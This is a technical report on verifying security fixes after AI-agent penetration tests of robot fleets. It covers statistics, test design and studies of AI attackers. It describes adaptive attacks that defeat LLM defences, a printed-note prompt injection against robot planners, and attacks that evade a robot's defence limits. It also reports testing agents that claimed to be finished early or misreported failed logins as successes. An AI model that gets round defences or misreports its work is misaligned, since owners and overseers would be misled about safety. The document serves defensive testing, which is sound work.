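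Testing in a container cannot show whether a cart still delivers its box, so some tasks have to run on real carts. The checks for these tasks need as much care as the success check for an attack. *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated fleet and counted a delivery as complete when the same robot had appeared in the pickup area and later in the drop-off area. This check is reasonable for testing routes, but an empty cart would pass it.

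### False passes

In a false pass, the attack fails for a reason unrelated to the fix. Patel and Almaiah ran PentestChain, their automated testing system, twice against the same Windows 7 machine. The first run found 530 open ports and confirmed two working attacks, while the second found 315 open ports and confirmed none. They suspect that the machine's firewall was in a different state. If somebody had installed a patch between the two runs, testers would probably have concluded that the patch worked.

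| What went wrong | Why it looks like a fix | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The target crashed, or its battery is flat | The robot does not move | Send an authorised command before and after the attack |
| The robot's address or message format changed | The attack never reaches the vulnerable code | Look for the attack message in the target's own log |
| The model that writes the attack text refused | The robot planner received nothing hostile | Save the text that reached the planner |
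| The success check broke | It reports no movement, whatever happens | Run it on the old version, where the attack should succeed |
| Another protection blocked the attack | The vulnerable code never ran | Compare the logged reason with the intended one |
| The defence stops the robot in every case | The attack fails, but so does ordinary work | Run legitimate tasks |

Chepuri and Srivastava recommend measuring physical safety, authorisation and task completion separately, so that a system does not appear secure merely because it stops the robot.

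A broken success check is hard to notice because its output may look normal. In one of Tuzov and colleagues' simulated runs, the software that plans the robots' routes reported "All agents arrived" while robot 0 was still at its starting position. The operator had asked for robot 0, but a new plan had dropped it from the list of robots the software checked for arrival. A success check should therefore take its list of robots from the original command and read their positions independently.

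The tester should count all of these runs as invalid, since a run in which the attack never took place cannot show whether the fix works. Patel and Almaiah sort runs into successes, refusals by the model, exhausted budgets and infrastructure errors, so that a lost connection does not count as a refusal. *PoCo* (2025), which concerns attacks on blockchain programs, puts attack scripts that no longer compile after a patch in a separate category and treats them as inconclusive. If a script fails because new firmware changed the robot's message format, the tester should also treat the result as inconclusive, then adapt the script. The adapted attack has to work on an unrepaired copy before its failure on the new firmware counts as evidence that the fix works.

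Checking a fix is easier if the tester recorded why the attack worked. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, point out that when a stored attack fails, testers often cannot tell whether the weakness is gone or the attack no longer fits the system. They therefore store each attack with an explanation of why it worked, the condition it needs, and the evidence that would disprove the explanation. For the borrowed token, the explanation is that the gate relies on the name in the command, and the condition is that the attacker has another robot's valid token. The explanation would be disproved if the gate refused that token even when the command carried the matching name. A tester could use this note to rebuild the attack after the original script stopped working.

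### Check commands from PentestChain

Some testing systems write their own check for each fix. For every service it detects, PentestChain produces a plan with the risk, the steps to fix it, and a command to verify the fix. Patel and Almaiah report the number of plans for three runs against a practice server, and each run produced 13 or 14.

One plan for a file-transfer program with a backdoor was to remove or upgrade the program and block its port at the firewall. The check command then scanned the port to test whether the backdoor still responded.

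The check is convenient, but it doesn't show which of the two steps the owner has taken. If the owner blocks the port but forgets the upgrade, a scan from outside the firewall gets no response and the repair looks complete. Anyone who later reopens the port exposes the backdoor again. It would be better to run the scan from inside the firewall as well, or to read the program's version number.

Patel and Almaiah say that PentestChain verified fixes using the connection that its attack had opened, but they report no results. This check is useful because an intruder who is already inside may still have access after the repair, but it does not show whether a new attack would work. Patel and Almaiah's future work includes a system that applies a fix, checks it and reverses it if necessary. Their targets were ordinary computers, so none of the check commands measured a robot's movement.

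### Repairing the borrowed token

The warehouse's token already names one cart and expires after ten minutes. The engineer corrects the gate's comparison of names and tightens two related rules:

- **One robot.** The gate looks up which machine will receive the command and compares it with the machine in the signed token. It ignores the name in the command.
- **An expiry time.** The gate still checks the time for every command. If a token expires while a cart is moving, the gate now also stops the cart.
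- **A single use.** Each token can start only one mission. The gate permanently records the token's serial number when the mission starts. Numbered commands prevent replays within the mission.

One of these rules can hide a fault in another. Suppose Cart 2 has already started its mission when the script sends the token to Cart 1. The gate may refuse because the token has been used, even if the check for the correct robot is still broken. An attacker who copied the token and sent it to Cart 1 before Cart 2 started would still get through. The script therefore needs a fresh, unused token, and the log should give "wrong robot" as the reason for the refusal.

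| Kind of test | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Sends Cart 1 a command with Cart 2's unused token and the name "Cart 2" | Refused, wrong robot; the wheels stay still |
| Variant | Repeats this for the other five pairings of carts | Refused, wrong robot |
| Variant | Sends Cart 2's token to the arm | Refused, wrong robot |
| Variant | Leaves the name out, or changes its spelling | Refused, wrong robot |
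| Variant | Changes the robot named inside the token | Refused, invalid signature |
| Variant | Uses Cart 2's token on Cart 2 just after it expires | Refused, expired |
| Variant | Repeats a recorded command during the mission | Refused, old command number |
| Variant | Starts a second mission with the token before it expires | Refused, already used |
| Variant | Does the same after restoring the controller from a backup | Refused, already used |
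| Variant | Sends two requests to start a mission with one token at the same moment | Exactly one mission starts |
| Legitimate | Cart 2 carries a box from shelf 14 to the packing table | The box arrives |
| Legitimate | Cart 2 starts its mission after an attacker has tried its token on Cart 1 | The mission starts |
| Legitimate | Cart 2 loses its wireless connection for five seconds | The mission continues |
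| Legitimate | Cart 2 breaks down, and the supervisor issues a new token for Cart 3 | Cart 3 finishes the job |
| Legitimate | All three carts and the arm work at once | All jobs finish |
| Stop | Somebody presses the red button while a loaded cart is moving | The cart stops within the owner's limit |
| Stop | An operator sends a software stop after the token has expired | The cart stops within the owner's limit |
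| Stop | The token expires while the cart is moving | The cart stops within the owner's limit |

Several of the legitimate tasks test for damage that the new rules could cause. If the gate marks a token as used when it refuses an attack, an attacker can cancel Cart 2's mission by trying Cart 2's token on another cart. If the gate treats a reconnection as a second use, every gap in wireless coverage ends a mission.

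The software stop needs its own test because the gate might require a valid token for every command, including stop commands, and a cart should always be able to stop without a mission. The red buttons should work as before, but the tester should measure them again if the update also changed the motor controllers. The tester should also check whether the gate has become slower, because a cart would then travel further before a software stop takes effect.

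Most of these tests can run in containers. The original attack, the deliveries and the stop tests should also run on real carts, with the cart on a stand for the attack, as before. The backup test is the most likely to fail, unless the engineer keeps the record of used tokens outside the backup or has the mission service cancel all outstanding tokens after a backup is restored.

### Repeating tests when chance is involved

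The token repair is deterministic, so the gate makes the same decision whenever it receives the same command in the same state. Before the repair, the attack succeeded in all 40 valid runs. After it, a few valid refusals are good evidence that this particular attack no longer works, and the tester learns more from trying a new variant than from repeating the same attack. Some repeats are still useful when timing matters, such as when two requests arrive simultaneously.

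Other fixes, such as an extra instruction to the robot planner, further training or a filter that uses a language model, may make an attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out. The tester then has to estimate the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that pass the success check.

Suppose an attack worked 30% of the time before such a fix, and the tester then sees five failed attacks in a row. With no fix at all, this would happen with probability

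(1 − 0.3)⁵ = 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17.

So 17% of useless fixes would pass this test. Nine runs would reduce the figure to about 4%.

The tester also wants to know how often the attack could still work. If it fails in all n independent runs, the calculation for the 40 failed Bluetooth attempts gives a 95% upper bound p on its success rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Failed attacks in a row | Chance of this result if the attack still works 30% of the time | 95% upper bound on the attack success rate |
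|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 45% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 14% |
| 60 | Practically 0 | 4.9% |
| 300 | Practically 0 | 1.0% |

If an attack fails in all n runs and n is fairly large, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is roughly 3/n. Twenty such runs are enough to show that the fix did something, but not that the attack has become rare. In the Singapore experiment, printed notes still succeeded in 6.7% of trials with GPT-4o after the researchers had told it to ignore text in the scene. A tester who ran ten trials with that instruction in place would have about a 50% chance of seeing no successful attack.

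Whether a 1% attack success rate is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. If carts pass a misleading note 100 times and each pass independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For dangerous movements, a deterministic rule in the command gate is preferable to relying on the planner, even an improved one.

Even a targeted probabilistic fix can leave a lot of risk. Mao and colleagues tested attacks on AI agents that write code and run commands, and designed patches for the conditions that made the attacks possible, such as a missing permission check before a sensitive action. The patches reduced the average attack success rate by 41 percentage points, clearly more than general filters did, but about a third of the attacks still worked.

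#### When the runs are not independent

The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of success and that no run affects another. This often fails in practice:

- A planner may return a stored answer, or use settings that make it give nearly the same answer each time. Sixty runs then contain little more information than one.
- If nobody clears the planner's conversation history between runs, an early attack can make it suspicious of later ones.
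- A cloud provider may replace the planner's model halfway through the test, so the early runs describe a system that no longer exists.
- Three notes tried 20 times each are 60 runs but only three notes. The 4.9% applies to that mixture and not to a fourth note.
- With 20 notes tried three times each, the average may be low while one note remains effective. Three failures in a row leave an upper bound of 63% for that note.

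The tester also has to decide on the number of runs in advance and count every valid one. If one attack in 60 succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is about 7.7%, compared with 4.9% if none do. The tester should not replace that run with a clean one after adjusting the fix, because the other 59 runs tested a different version.

Tuzov and colleagues disclose such a case, though in a test of ordinary work. Three of five runs with one model finished all their tasks. The researchers then added a rule against sending two robots to the same pickup and replaced the two unfinished runs with successful repeats, so the final set shows five successes out of five. If each run had a 60% chance of success without the rule, two successes in a row would still happen 36% of the time. The researchers say their results do not measure the rule's effect. In three other runs, the fleet finished its tasks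 despite a duplicate assignment, so this fault does not always prevent success.

### Attackers who adapt to the fix

A regression suite shows whether old attacks still fail. An attacker who knows about the fix will try something else, so a suite that never changes gradually becomes a worse guide to the robot's security.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows that language model defences that stop standard attacks can fail against attacks adapted to them. It examines 12 published defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences rely on wording that emphasises the user's real task. A standard set of attacks succeeded against these two as rarely as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded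 more than 95% of the time.

The researchers deliberately gave the attacker a lot of computing power, so an ordinary intruder might do worse. They also tested software rather than robots. Still, the gap is so large that an owner should not use a low success rate on a fixed list of attacks to estimate what a determined attacker could achieve.

#### Eight generations of attack and defence

In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let AI agents attack and defend simulated robots in turn. In each generation, several agents wrote attack programs and another agent wrote a defence. The software froze the programs and ran them against each other, and a separate referee judged each run from the simulator's own data. The agents received the results and their opponents' code, then wrote the next generation of programs.

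The researchers did this for eight generations with a self-driving car and eight with Unitree's G1 humanoid. In each generation, the car had to drive 60 metres along an empty road against five attackers. It reached its goal in 18 of 40 runs, timed out in 16 and crashed in six.

The driving test had a mixed result because a defence that worked in generation 3 failed against an attack in generation 4. In generation 2, all five attacks made the car time out. In generation 3, the defending agent added a backup driver that sent commands directly to the car's controls. The car then reached its goal every time, so a tester who stopped there would have reported five successful defences out of five. However, the backup driver switched itself off when it detected another program sending the same kind of command. In generation 4, an attacker sent such commands on purpose, the backup driver switched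 off, and the car crashed.

The humanoid had to walk 3 metres. Each generation included one run without attack or defence, one with only the defence, five with only an attack, and 15 with both. This is a useful design for testing any fix, because it can show whether the attack works and whether the defence disturbs normal work. The researchers scored each defence by the share of the damage that it repaired:

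ρ = (q_J − q_A) / (q_C − q_A), limited to values between 0 and 1.

Here q_C is the quality of an undisturbed walk, q_A the quality under attack without the defence, and q_J the quality under attack with the defence. If an attack reduces the quality from 1 to 0.2 and the defence raises it to 0.6, ρ is 0.5. When an attack caused almost no damage, the researchers counted only whether the robot reached its goal.

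When there was no attack, the robot always completed its walk, with or without the defences. In 30 of the 40 attack-only runs, the attack stopped the robot from finishing. Those 30 attacks were then repeated three times each with the defences on, and the robot reached its goal in only 11 of the 90 runs (12%).

The other ten attacks had no such effect when each was run once without a defence. Yet the published totals imply that the robot failed in 16 of the 30 runs that paired these attacks with a defence. Some of the attacks may work only part of the time, or the defence may have reacted to a harmless disturbance in a way that made the robot fall. An owner should therefore run legitimate tasks both with and without an attack under way.

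Attackers also got around numerical limits in the humanoid's defence. One attack gradually falsified the robot's tilt reading, and the early values stayed below the defence's limit of 0.35 radians. The defending agent lowered the limit to 0.22, after which the robot completed two of three walks. Later attackers kept other false readings just below the limits for speed and rotation. In the warehouse, variant tests should include values just inside each limit and small errors that build up over time.

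#### Old attacks have to stay in the suite

After those two successful walks, the program that assigned the attackers' roles dropped the tilt attack, so nobody knows whether the tilt defence still worked in generation 8. The study's score was also the median of three runs, so a single failure did not count against the defence. A robot that falls in one run out of three has not been fixed, though the score may be adequate for guiding the next generation.

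The agents could test their humanoid programs against frozen earlier opponents before submitting them, and they did so in 57 of 253 practice tests. These tests did not count towards the score, and the study did not systematically check the final defence against all earlier attacks. Benaharon and colleagues leave such checks to future work. They also completed only one series of eight generations for each robot, and another series might develop quite differently. The results are good evidence that a defence can fail as soon as the attacker adapts, but not of how often this would happen.

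An owner can combine the two kinds of test. After each change, the regression suite reruns every old attack. Before a major release, the testing agent also receives a description of the fixes and a set amount of time to get around them. Any attack that succeeds becomes a new regression test once the tester has confirmed it.

The tester should also keep a container with the old, vulnerable version and occasionally run the suite on it. If an attack no longer works there, the test has probably broken.

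A new language model in the robot planner counts as a change, even if all other software stays the same. Old attacks remain useful after such a change. When Mao and colleagues tried attack ideas from one model on another, the ideas succeeded on average 88% as often as ideas developed for the second model. The result comes from coding agents, but it is a good reason to keep the existing suite when the manufacturer upgrades the planner.

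### Retesting a whole fleet

Searches of research papers and the web found no published test of an AI-controlled group of robots that reports both the attack scripts and the results of rerunning them after a fix. Such a test may exist, perhaps in a manufacturer's private records.

A few studies come close to testing a group of robots before and after a repair. *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (2026) examines attacks through the communication between robots controlled by language models. It compares the robots' instructions with and without safety constraints, but it does not repair a flaw and then retest. Benaharon and colleagues retest defences repeatedly, but on one robot at a time.

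Tuzov and colleagues ran the simulated fleet of 20 robots before and after a software change, without an attacker. Before the change, two robots had to deliver to the same point, and both runs completed eight of nine tasks. The new version sent the robots to points 1.5 metres apart within the delivery area, and all three runs completed all nine tasks. Tuzov and colleagues do not credit the change with the improvement, because other parts of the software and the connection to the language model also differed. In all 18 of the runs they selected, the software also included changes that its recorded version number did not cover. A security retest with this problem could not establish which version had passed.

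Robots in a fleet may not all receive an update at the same time. In the warehouse, the token repair runs on the shared controller and protects all four machines at once. A repair to the motor controllers has to reach each cart separately, and a cart that is charging or switched off may miss it. The tester should therefore run the original attack on every cart, then repeat it with one cart still on the old firmware to see whether an intruder could use that cart to reach the others.

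## What an autonomous test can and cannot establish

Suppose the repaired warehouse passes its whole regression suite and the testing agent finds nothing new. These results support limited claims about the carts' security, but they don't justify the owner telling customers that the carts are secure.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This weakness exists | An attack passes the success check and works again from the same starting state | It may do less harm, or work less often, outside the test bed |
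| This fix stops this attack | The attack script works on the old version and fails on the new one for the intended reason | Another attack may reach the same fault |
| The test covered this attack class | Varied attempts on every interface and in every listed state, by an agent that finds most of the weaknesses testers plant for it | Nobody thought of the right variant or state |
| This system is secure | No test can supply it | An untried attack, a rare state or a more capable attacker |

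One confirmed attack shows that a system has a weakness, but showing that the system is secure would require ruling out every attack in every state of the robots, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

A test without findings still counts for something. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 50% chance that the system has a certain kind of weakness, and the agent finds such weaknesses 60% of the time. If the agent finds nothing, the chance that the weakness is there falls to

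0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29.

If an early prototype has a 90% chance of having the weakness, a clean test lowers that chance only to 78%. A system can also have many kinds of weakness. If ten independent kinds each had a 29% chance of remaining, the chance that the system had none of them would be 0.71¹⁰, or about 3%.

The owner can make a narrower statement instead, for example that an agent with access to the wireless network but no passwords attacked the three carts for 40 hours in October 2026 and could not make them move. Customers can compare these conditions with their own building and the attackers they expect.

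### The same target, 400 times

The 60% in this calculation is hard to know because an agent can get different results from the same target. Erdem (2026) measured this variation in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* by running four language models 100 times each. According to a survey he cites, earlier studies typically ran each model between one and ten times.

The target was a honeypot, a computer deliberately made easy to attack. It had a web shop open to SQL injection, a remote login with a weak password, and a file server that anyone could access. Each model could take up to 25 steps. The prompt named suitable tools and listed the phases of the attack, so the task was easier than finding weaknesses in an unfamiliar robot.

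| Model | Exploited all three services | Web shop | Remote login | Listed the server's files | Read the passwords stored there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85% | 92% | 92% | 85% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 69% | 63% | 61% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 69% | 83% | 98% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25% | 44% | 42% | 79% | 60% |

A tester who ran Qwen once would have had a 56% chance of missing the web shop's weakness. Five independent runs would have reduced this to about 5%, so repetition helps when an agent misses something by chance.

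Repeated runs help much less when the agent consistently skips the same step. Gemini did best overall but almost never read the stored passwords. After 20 runs, there would still be a 67% chance that it had never read them, whereas running Qwen and GPT-4o-mini once each would give an 81% chance that at least one of them did. Gemini and Claude also never tried a password from the file server on the remote login. In a robot fleet, either could have reported no finding for shared credentials, even after 100 runs.

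The reason for this behavior is unclear. Qwen had access to its whole conversation, while the other three had little more than their last five exchanges, so what Gemini found may have dropped out of its history. But GPT-4o-mini had the same short history and still reused passwords in 49 runs.

Many of the failed runs would have looked like clean tests. In 52 runs, Qwen reported that it was done before it had exploited all three services. Gemini stopped early in eight runs because its scan suggested the computer was switched off, although a firewall was just ignoring one type of message. A cart in standby could mislead an agent in the same way.

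Claude's 61% success rate reflects an overload of Anthropic's servers more than the model's ability. The overload interrupted 42 of Claude's runs, and all 58 uninterrupted runs succeeded. An earlier draft of the study counted the errors as refusals by the model. A tester who records only "no finding" could make a worse mistake by counting an outage as evidence that the robot is secure.

The ranking of the models is also uncertain because Claude ran with a higher randomness setting and the models attacked two copies of the honeypot. These differences don't affect the main result that the same model with the same instructions often succeeds in one run and fails in the next. All four models are old or small, so current models would probably miss less on such an easy target.

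### Five successes in five runs

The success of Somma and colleagues with Llama 3.3 70B, in all five runs of their robotics exercise, looks different in this light. By the same kind of calculation as for failed attacks, the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval for the true success rate p is

p = 0.025^(1/5) ≈ 0.48.

So the system might fail in about half of runs and still produce this result. A one-sided bound, like those for repairs, puts the whole 5% error probability at one end and gives a lower limit of 55%. The researchers would have needed about 35 successes in a row to raise the two-sided bound to 90%. Running that many trials seems feasible with containers.

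Even 35 successes would only describe how this agent performs on this container network, not its success rate in a factory with other robots. That the weakness exists is much better established, since a single run was enough to show that a program without a password could read messages from the simulated ROS 1 robot.

### How much comes from the model

When an agent finds more than its predecessor, the improvement may come from the language model or from the software around it. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) separated the two by testing Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, without any special machinery for security testing. The test used 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications, each with a hidden code that the agent had to retrieve. The study ran Codex twice with each of three models and compared its results with the published scores of two specialised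 systems that used the same models.

| Model | Plain Codex, average | Solved at least once | Solved in only one of two passes | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 81 | 22 | MAPTA, 76.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 92 | 18 | PentestGPT V2, 85.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 99 | 6 | No comparison |

The specialised machinery added 9.6 and 5.2 percentage points, while replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 added 25. The newer model also had a higher spending limit, but it solved 89 tasks within GPT-5's limit of $0.75 each, so the higher limit doesn't explain most of the gain. Adding detailed security instructions to the prompt made plain Codex slightly worse and more expensive.

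The 5.2-point difference is weak evidence that PentestGPT V2's machinery helps. It corresponds to about five tasks, and plain Codex solved 18 tasks in only one of two identical passes. Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun the specialised systems, and they had to repair about 40 of the applications before using them.

Each run had a new hidden code, so a model could not repeat an old answer, but it may still have learned how to solve a public challenge. He et al. list a benchmark, CTFusion, that detected 71 cases of memorisation. Success fell by 29% after those cases were removed.

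The software around the model seems to matter more on a large target. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested several agents on a university network with about 8,000 computers and other devices in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. With the same model, GPT-5, their own system ARTEMIS scored 53.2 points, Codex 38.6 and a simpler agent, CyAgent, 19.4. On a set of small capture-the-flag tasks, ARTEMIS and CyAgent were nearly equal, at 48.6% and 45.9%. ARTEMIS keeps a task list and notes, which are probably more useful over ten hours on a network than on a single web page.

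A robot system has more interfaces than a web page but far fewer machines than a university, so either result could apply. Somma and colleagues did not test a plain coding agent on their containers, so we can't tell how much their added components contribute.

### Weaknesses outside the answer key

Because a benchmark's designers know which vulnerabilities it contains, they can measure what an agent misses. In *AgentXploit*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 72 known vulnerabilities in 12 open-source AI-agent projects. These projects are a better comparison for a robot planner than ordinary web shops, since some of their vulnerabilities let a document mislead a language model into misusing a tool.

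The AgentXploit system uses one agent to search the source code for a possible attack and another to try it on the running program. Separate software checks the result. AgentXploit exploited 59.3% of the vulnerabilities on average over three runs, close to the 60% assumed above. Codex exploited 38.4%, or 46.3% when given the same token budget per task as AgentXploit (a limit on how much text the model can process).

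Finding the weakness was harder than exploiting it. When Liang and colleagues described the vulnerability in advance, the second agent succeeded 88.0% of the time. In one run without descriptions, 20 of the 29 failures happened because the first agent did not find the right path through the code. Agents are therefore more useful for confirming a known weakness or trying to break a repair than for showing that a tester has covered a whole attack class.

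AgentXploit also found eight valid vulnerabilities that were not in the answer key. They came from four of the projects, and some let an attacker run commands. None counted towards the 59.3% score. The score also cannot include unlisted vulnerabilities that AgentXploit missed, because nobody knows how many there are. A robot under test has no answer key, so this kind of score cannot be calculated for it.

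Some of the weaknesses that an agent reports from reading code are not real. Liang and colleagues checked all five candidates that the first agent reported for one project, OpenHands. Two fell within the benchmark's scope, one was a real weakness outside it, and two were false. Five candidates from one project are too few to estimate a general error rate, but the two false ones show why a weakness suspected from code needs to be confirmed with a working attack.

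An agent's decision to stop is also poor evidence that it has covered everything. In 92 of 216 runs with the default budget, Codex declared itself finished without succeeding, and in 88 of these it still had budget left. On the university network, Codex stopped in under 20 minutes, while the human testers worked for up to ten hours.

#### Estimating what remains

One way to estimate the number of undiscovered weaknesses is to run two tests and compare their findings. Biologists estimate animal populations like this, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones they catch again. If the first test finds n₁ weaknesses, the second n₂, and m are the same, the estimated total is

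N ≈ n₁n₂ / m.

The formula can greatly underestimate how many weaknesses remain, as the web application results show. Plain Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 tasks in each of two passes, and 59 of them were the same. Together the passes solved 81 tasks and left 23 unsolved. At least 18 of those 23 were solvable, because GPT-5.5 solved 99 tasks in total. But the formula gives 70 × 70 / 59 ≈ 83 solvable tasks, which would leave only about two to find. It assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find and that the tests are independent, but two runs of one agent tend to miss the same difficult weaknesses.

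A better check is to plant weaknesses in the test bed without telling the agent. In the warehouse, an engineer could remove the expiry check from one copy of the command gate, leave a shared password on two carts, and let a spare board accept an altered update. If the agent finds 12 of 20 planted faults, the tester has a rough detection rate of 60% for similar faults. The rate will be too high if the engineer plants only obvious ones.

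### Agents and professional testers

Human testers miss a lot too. Lin and colleagues asked ten professionals to attack the university network. Together, the ten found 49 different vulnerabilities, but nobody found more than 13, and most of the vulnerabilities were each found by only one or two people. One professional's test would therefore have been a poor basis for calling the network secure.

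The researchers ran ARTEMIS in two configurations and scored every participant on the difficulty and severity of their findings. The better configuration came second, ahead of nine of the ten human participants. Nine of its 11 findings were valid (82%), while eight of the ten people submitted no invalid findings. Each configuration ran only once, so the exact placing could easily change in a second run.

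ARTEMIS and the human testers also missed different weaknesses. Eight of the ten people took over Windows machines through a web page with a remote desktop. ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical page and reported only minor faults in it. But it broke into an old server that all the humans missed. They missed it because modern browsers would not open the server's page, while ARTEMIS used a command-line tool. An agent testing a robot might likewise overlook a weakness behind an arm's touch screen and find one in an old service port.

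ARTEMIS reported some failed logins as successful. After the failed attempts, the server sent it back to the login page with a code that normally means success. A person would have seen the login page and known at once that the login had failed. In a test of a robot system, the success check should look for something that only a real login allows, such as reading a planted record.

The researchers investigated why ARTEMIS missed certain weaknesses by giving one configuration hints about four that people had found. With hints of varying detail, it found each at least once. As in the AgentXploit results, the agent could carry out the attacks but often failed to notice the opportunity.

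The paper's abstract compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional. The $18 variant came seventh, and only 55% of its findings were valid. The variant that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the professional's average salary. Neither variant's cost includes the researcher who watched the agent throughout or the IT employee who monitored the network.

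The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed some actions they would normally have blocked. The comparison is therefore good evidence that an agent can find serious weaknesses on a real network, but not that it could do so undetected.

### What is different about robots

Nearly all these measurements come from websites, servers and ordinary networks. A robot also has physical effects that may not be visible in its software. A container test can establish a weakness, such as a command gate that accepts a false speed limit, but whether a loaded cart then tips over depends on the load, the floor and the wheels.

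A fix that works in the containers may fail on a busy wireless network, where delays are less regular. For example, when two requests with the same token arrive almost together, the repaired gate may correctly start only one mission in the containers but fail to do so over the wireless network. To check for this, the tester can record delays in the building and replay them in the test bed, then repeat a few attacks on the real network.

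Rare states are easy to miss even with many attempts. Imagine that a cart accepts an old token only in the two seconds after it restarts, and that it restarts once a day. If the agent attacks at 1,000 random moments, it has only about a 2% chance of hitting those two seconds:

1,000 × 2 / 86,400 ≈ 0.023.

An attacker who can crash a robot doesn't have to wait for it to enter an unusual state by chance. The tester should therefore list unusual states, such as starting up, reconnecting, charging and running out of battery, and put the robot into each one before attacking. Combinations of conditions quickly become too numerous to test, since ten that can each be on or off already give 1,024 states.

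A robot can also hurt someone without any breach of security. A cart with a valid token may slide on a wet floor, or the robot planner may misinterpret a legitimate instruction and park in front of a fire exit. The success checks would not detect either event, because every command was genuine and authorised. Even a security measure can be dangerous, for example if the gate stops a cart in a doorway when its token expires. The owner needs a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the machine could cause harm, as well as a penetration test.

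### Cheap and frequent retesting

Supporters of autonomous testing can reply that no test establishes security, and that a weekly agent run is better than a yearly expert visit. Lin and colleagues argue that human-led testing is expensive and cannot be done continuously. Agent runs can be very cheap. One pass by plain Codex over all 104 web applications cost an average of $27.71 with GPT-5 and $69.53 with GPT-5.5.

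This is a strong argument for systems that change often. Suppose someone accidentally opens an interface at a random time, tests take place at intervals of T, and each test has an independent chance q of finding the mistake. The mistake then stays undetected for an average of

T × (1/q − 1/2).

If each test has a 60% chance of finding a mistake (q = 0.6), finding it takes an average of 14 months with yearly tests and about eight days with weekly ones. An agent that finds only 20% of such mistakes in each test would take about a month on average with weekly tests, while yearly tests that always find them would take six months.

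If the agent never notices that kind of mistake, q is zero and the advantage disappears. Changing the model, the tools or the starting state between runs may help more than repeating an identical run.

Frequent tests also create work for people. The cheaper ARTEMIS configuration produced five invalid findings in one run. At that rate, weekly tests would produce about 260 invalid findings a year, though many would be repeats that software could remove. Tests on live robots need someone beside the stop button, so weekly tests should run in software containers, with physical tests after major changes.

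### How quickly results age

A clean result can become outdated even if nobody changes the robot, because newer models may succeed where the tested one failed. On the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network, GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra also took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra, so an attack that once took most of two days could finish overnight.

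Even at one point in time, models can differ widely in how often they break in. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) reports an experiment in which 19 models attacked 300 purpose-built servers, with success rates from 10.7% to 69.3%. Generally more capable models tended to succeed more often. A failure by one of the weakest models is therefore poor evidence about what the strongest would do.

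The result of a successful attack stays useful for longer than that of a failed one. If Llama 3.3 70B could read a robot's messages in March 2026, an attacker with a better model almost certainly can, unless someone has since fixed the flaw.

The cause of an old or small model's failure determines how much the failure still shows about a robot's security. DeepSeek V3.2 overlooked the ROS master in its own scan results, which gave the owner almost no evidence about security because a better model would probably notice it. If an agent instead sent a correctly formed command and the motor controller rejected its signature, the result should stay valid for longer, because a more capable model cannot simply guess the signing key. It might still steal the key or find another route.

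The tester should therefore record why each attempt failed, which model made it, and the date. When a much stronger model appears, the owner can then repeat the attempts that failed because of poor reasoning, even if the robots have not changed.

### Proofs, fuzzing and human testers

Other methods can answer some questions that an agent leaves open. In formal verification, engineers describe a system mathematically and prove that it always obeys a rule. Fuzzing means sending a program huge numbers of unusual or malformed inputs and watching for crashes or other errors.

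| Method | Strongest result | Main limitation | Good use in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | A rule holds for every input and state in the model | The model may differ from the real robot, and the rule may omit something important | The gate never accepts a token for the wrong cart |
| Fuzzing | A specific input reliably causes a fault | It can miss faults that need a meaningful sequence of steps or cause no visible error | Bluetooth messages and update files |
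| Testing agent | A working attack, often across several interfaces | Results vary, and the agent may stop early or overlook a whole kind of weakness | From a phone app to the gate and then to a cart |
| Human tester | A working attack, and questions about the design's assumptions | Time is expensive, and each person finds only part of what is there | Physical access, staff routines and unusual uses of the robots |

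The command gate suits formal verification because it is fairly small and its decisions follow fixed rules. A proof could cover every token and every order of messages, which no number of test runs can do. Formal verification does not suit the robot planner, because nobody can write an exact rule for every instruction, image and sensible response. An engineer can still prove that the gate never passes on a speed command above 1 metre per second, whatever the planner proposes, but that proof would not show that the wheels stay within the limit.

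Fuzzing is useful where a program reads external data. It can try millions of message lengths and number formats without running a language model, and could have found an overflow like the one in the G1's Bluetooth software. It is less likely to discover that a genuine token works on the wrong cart. That attack doesn't cause a crash, so the fuzzer needs a check that compares the token with the cart.

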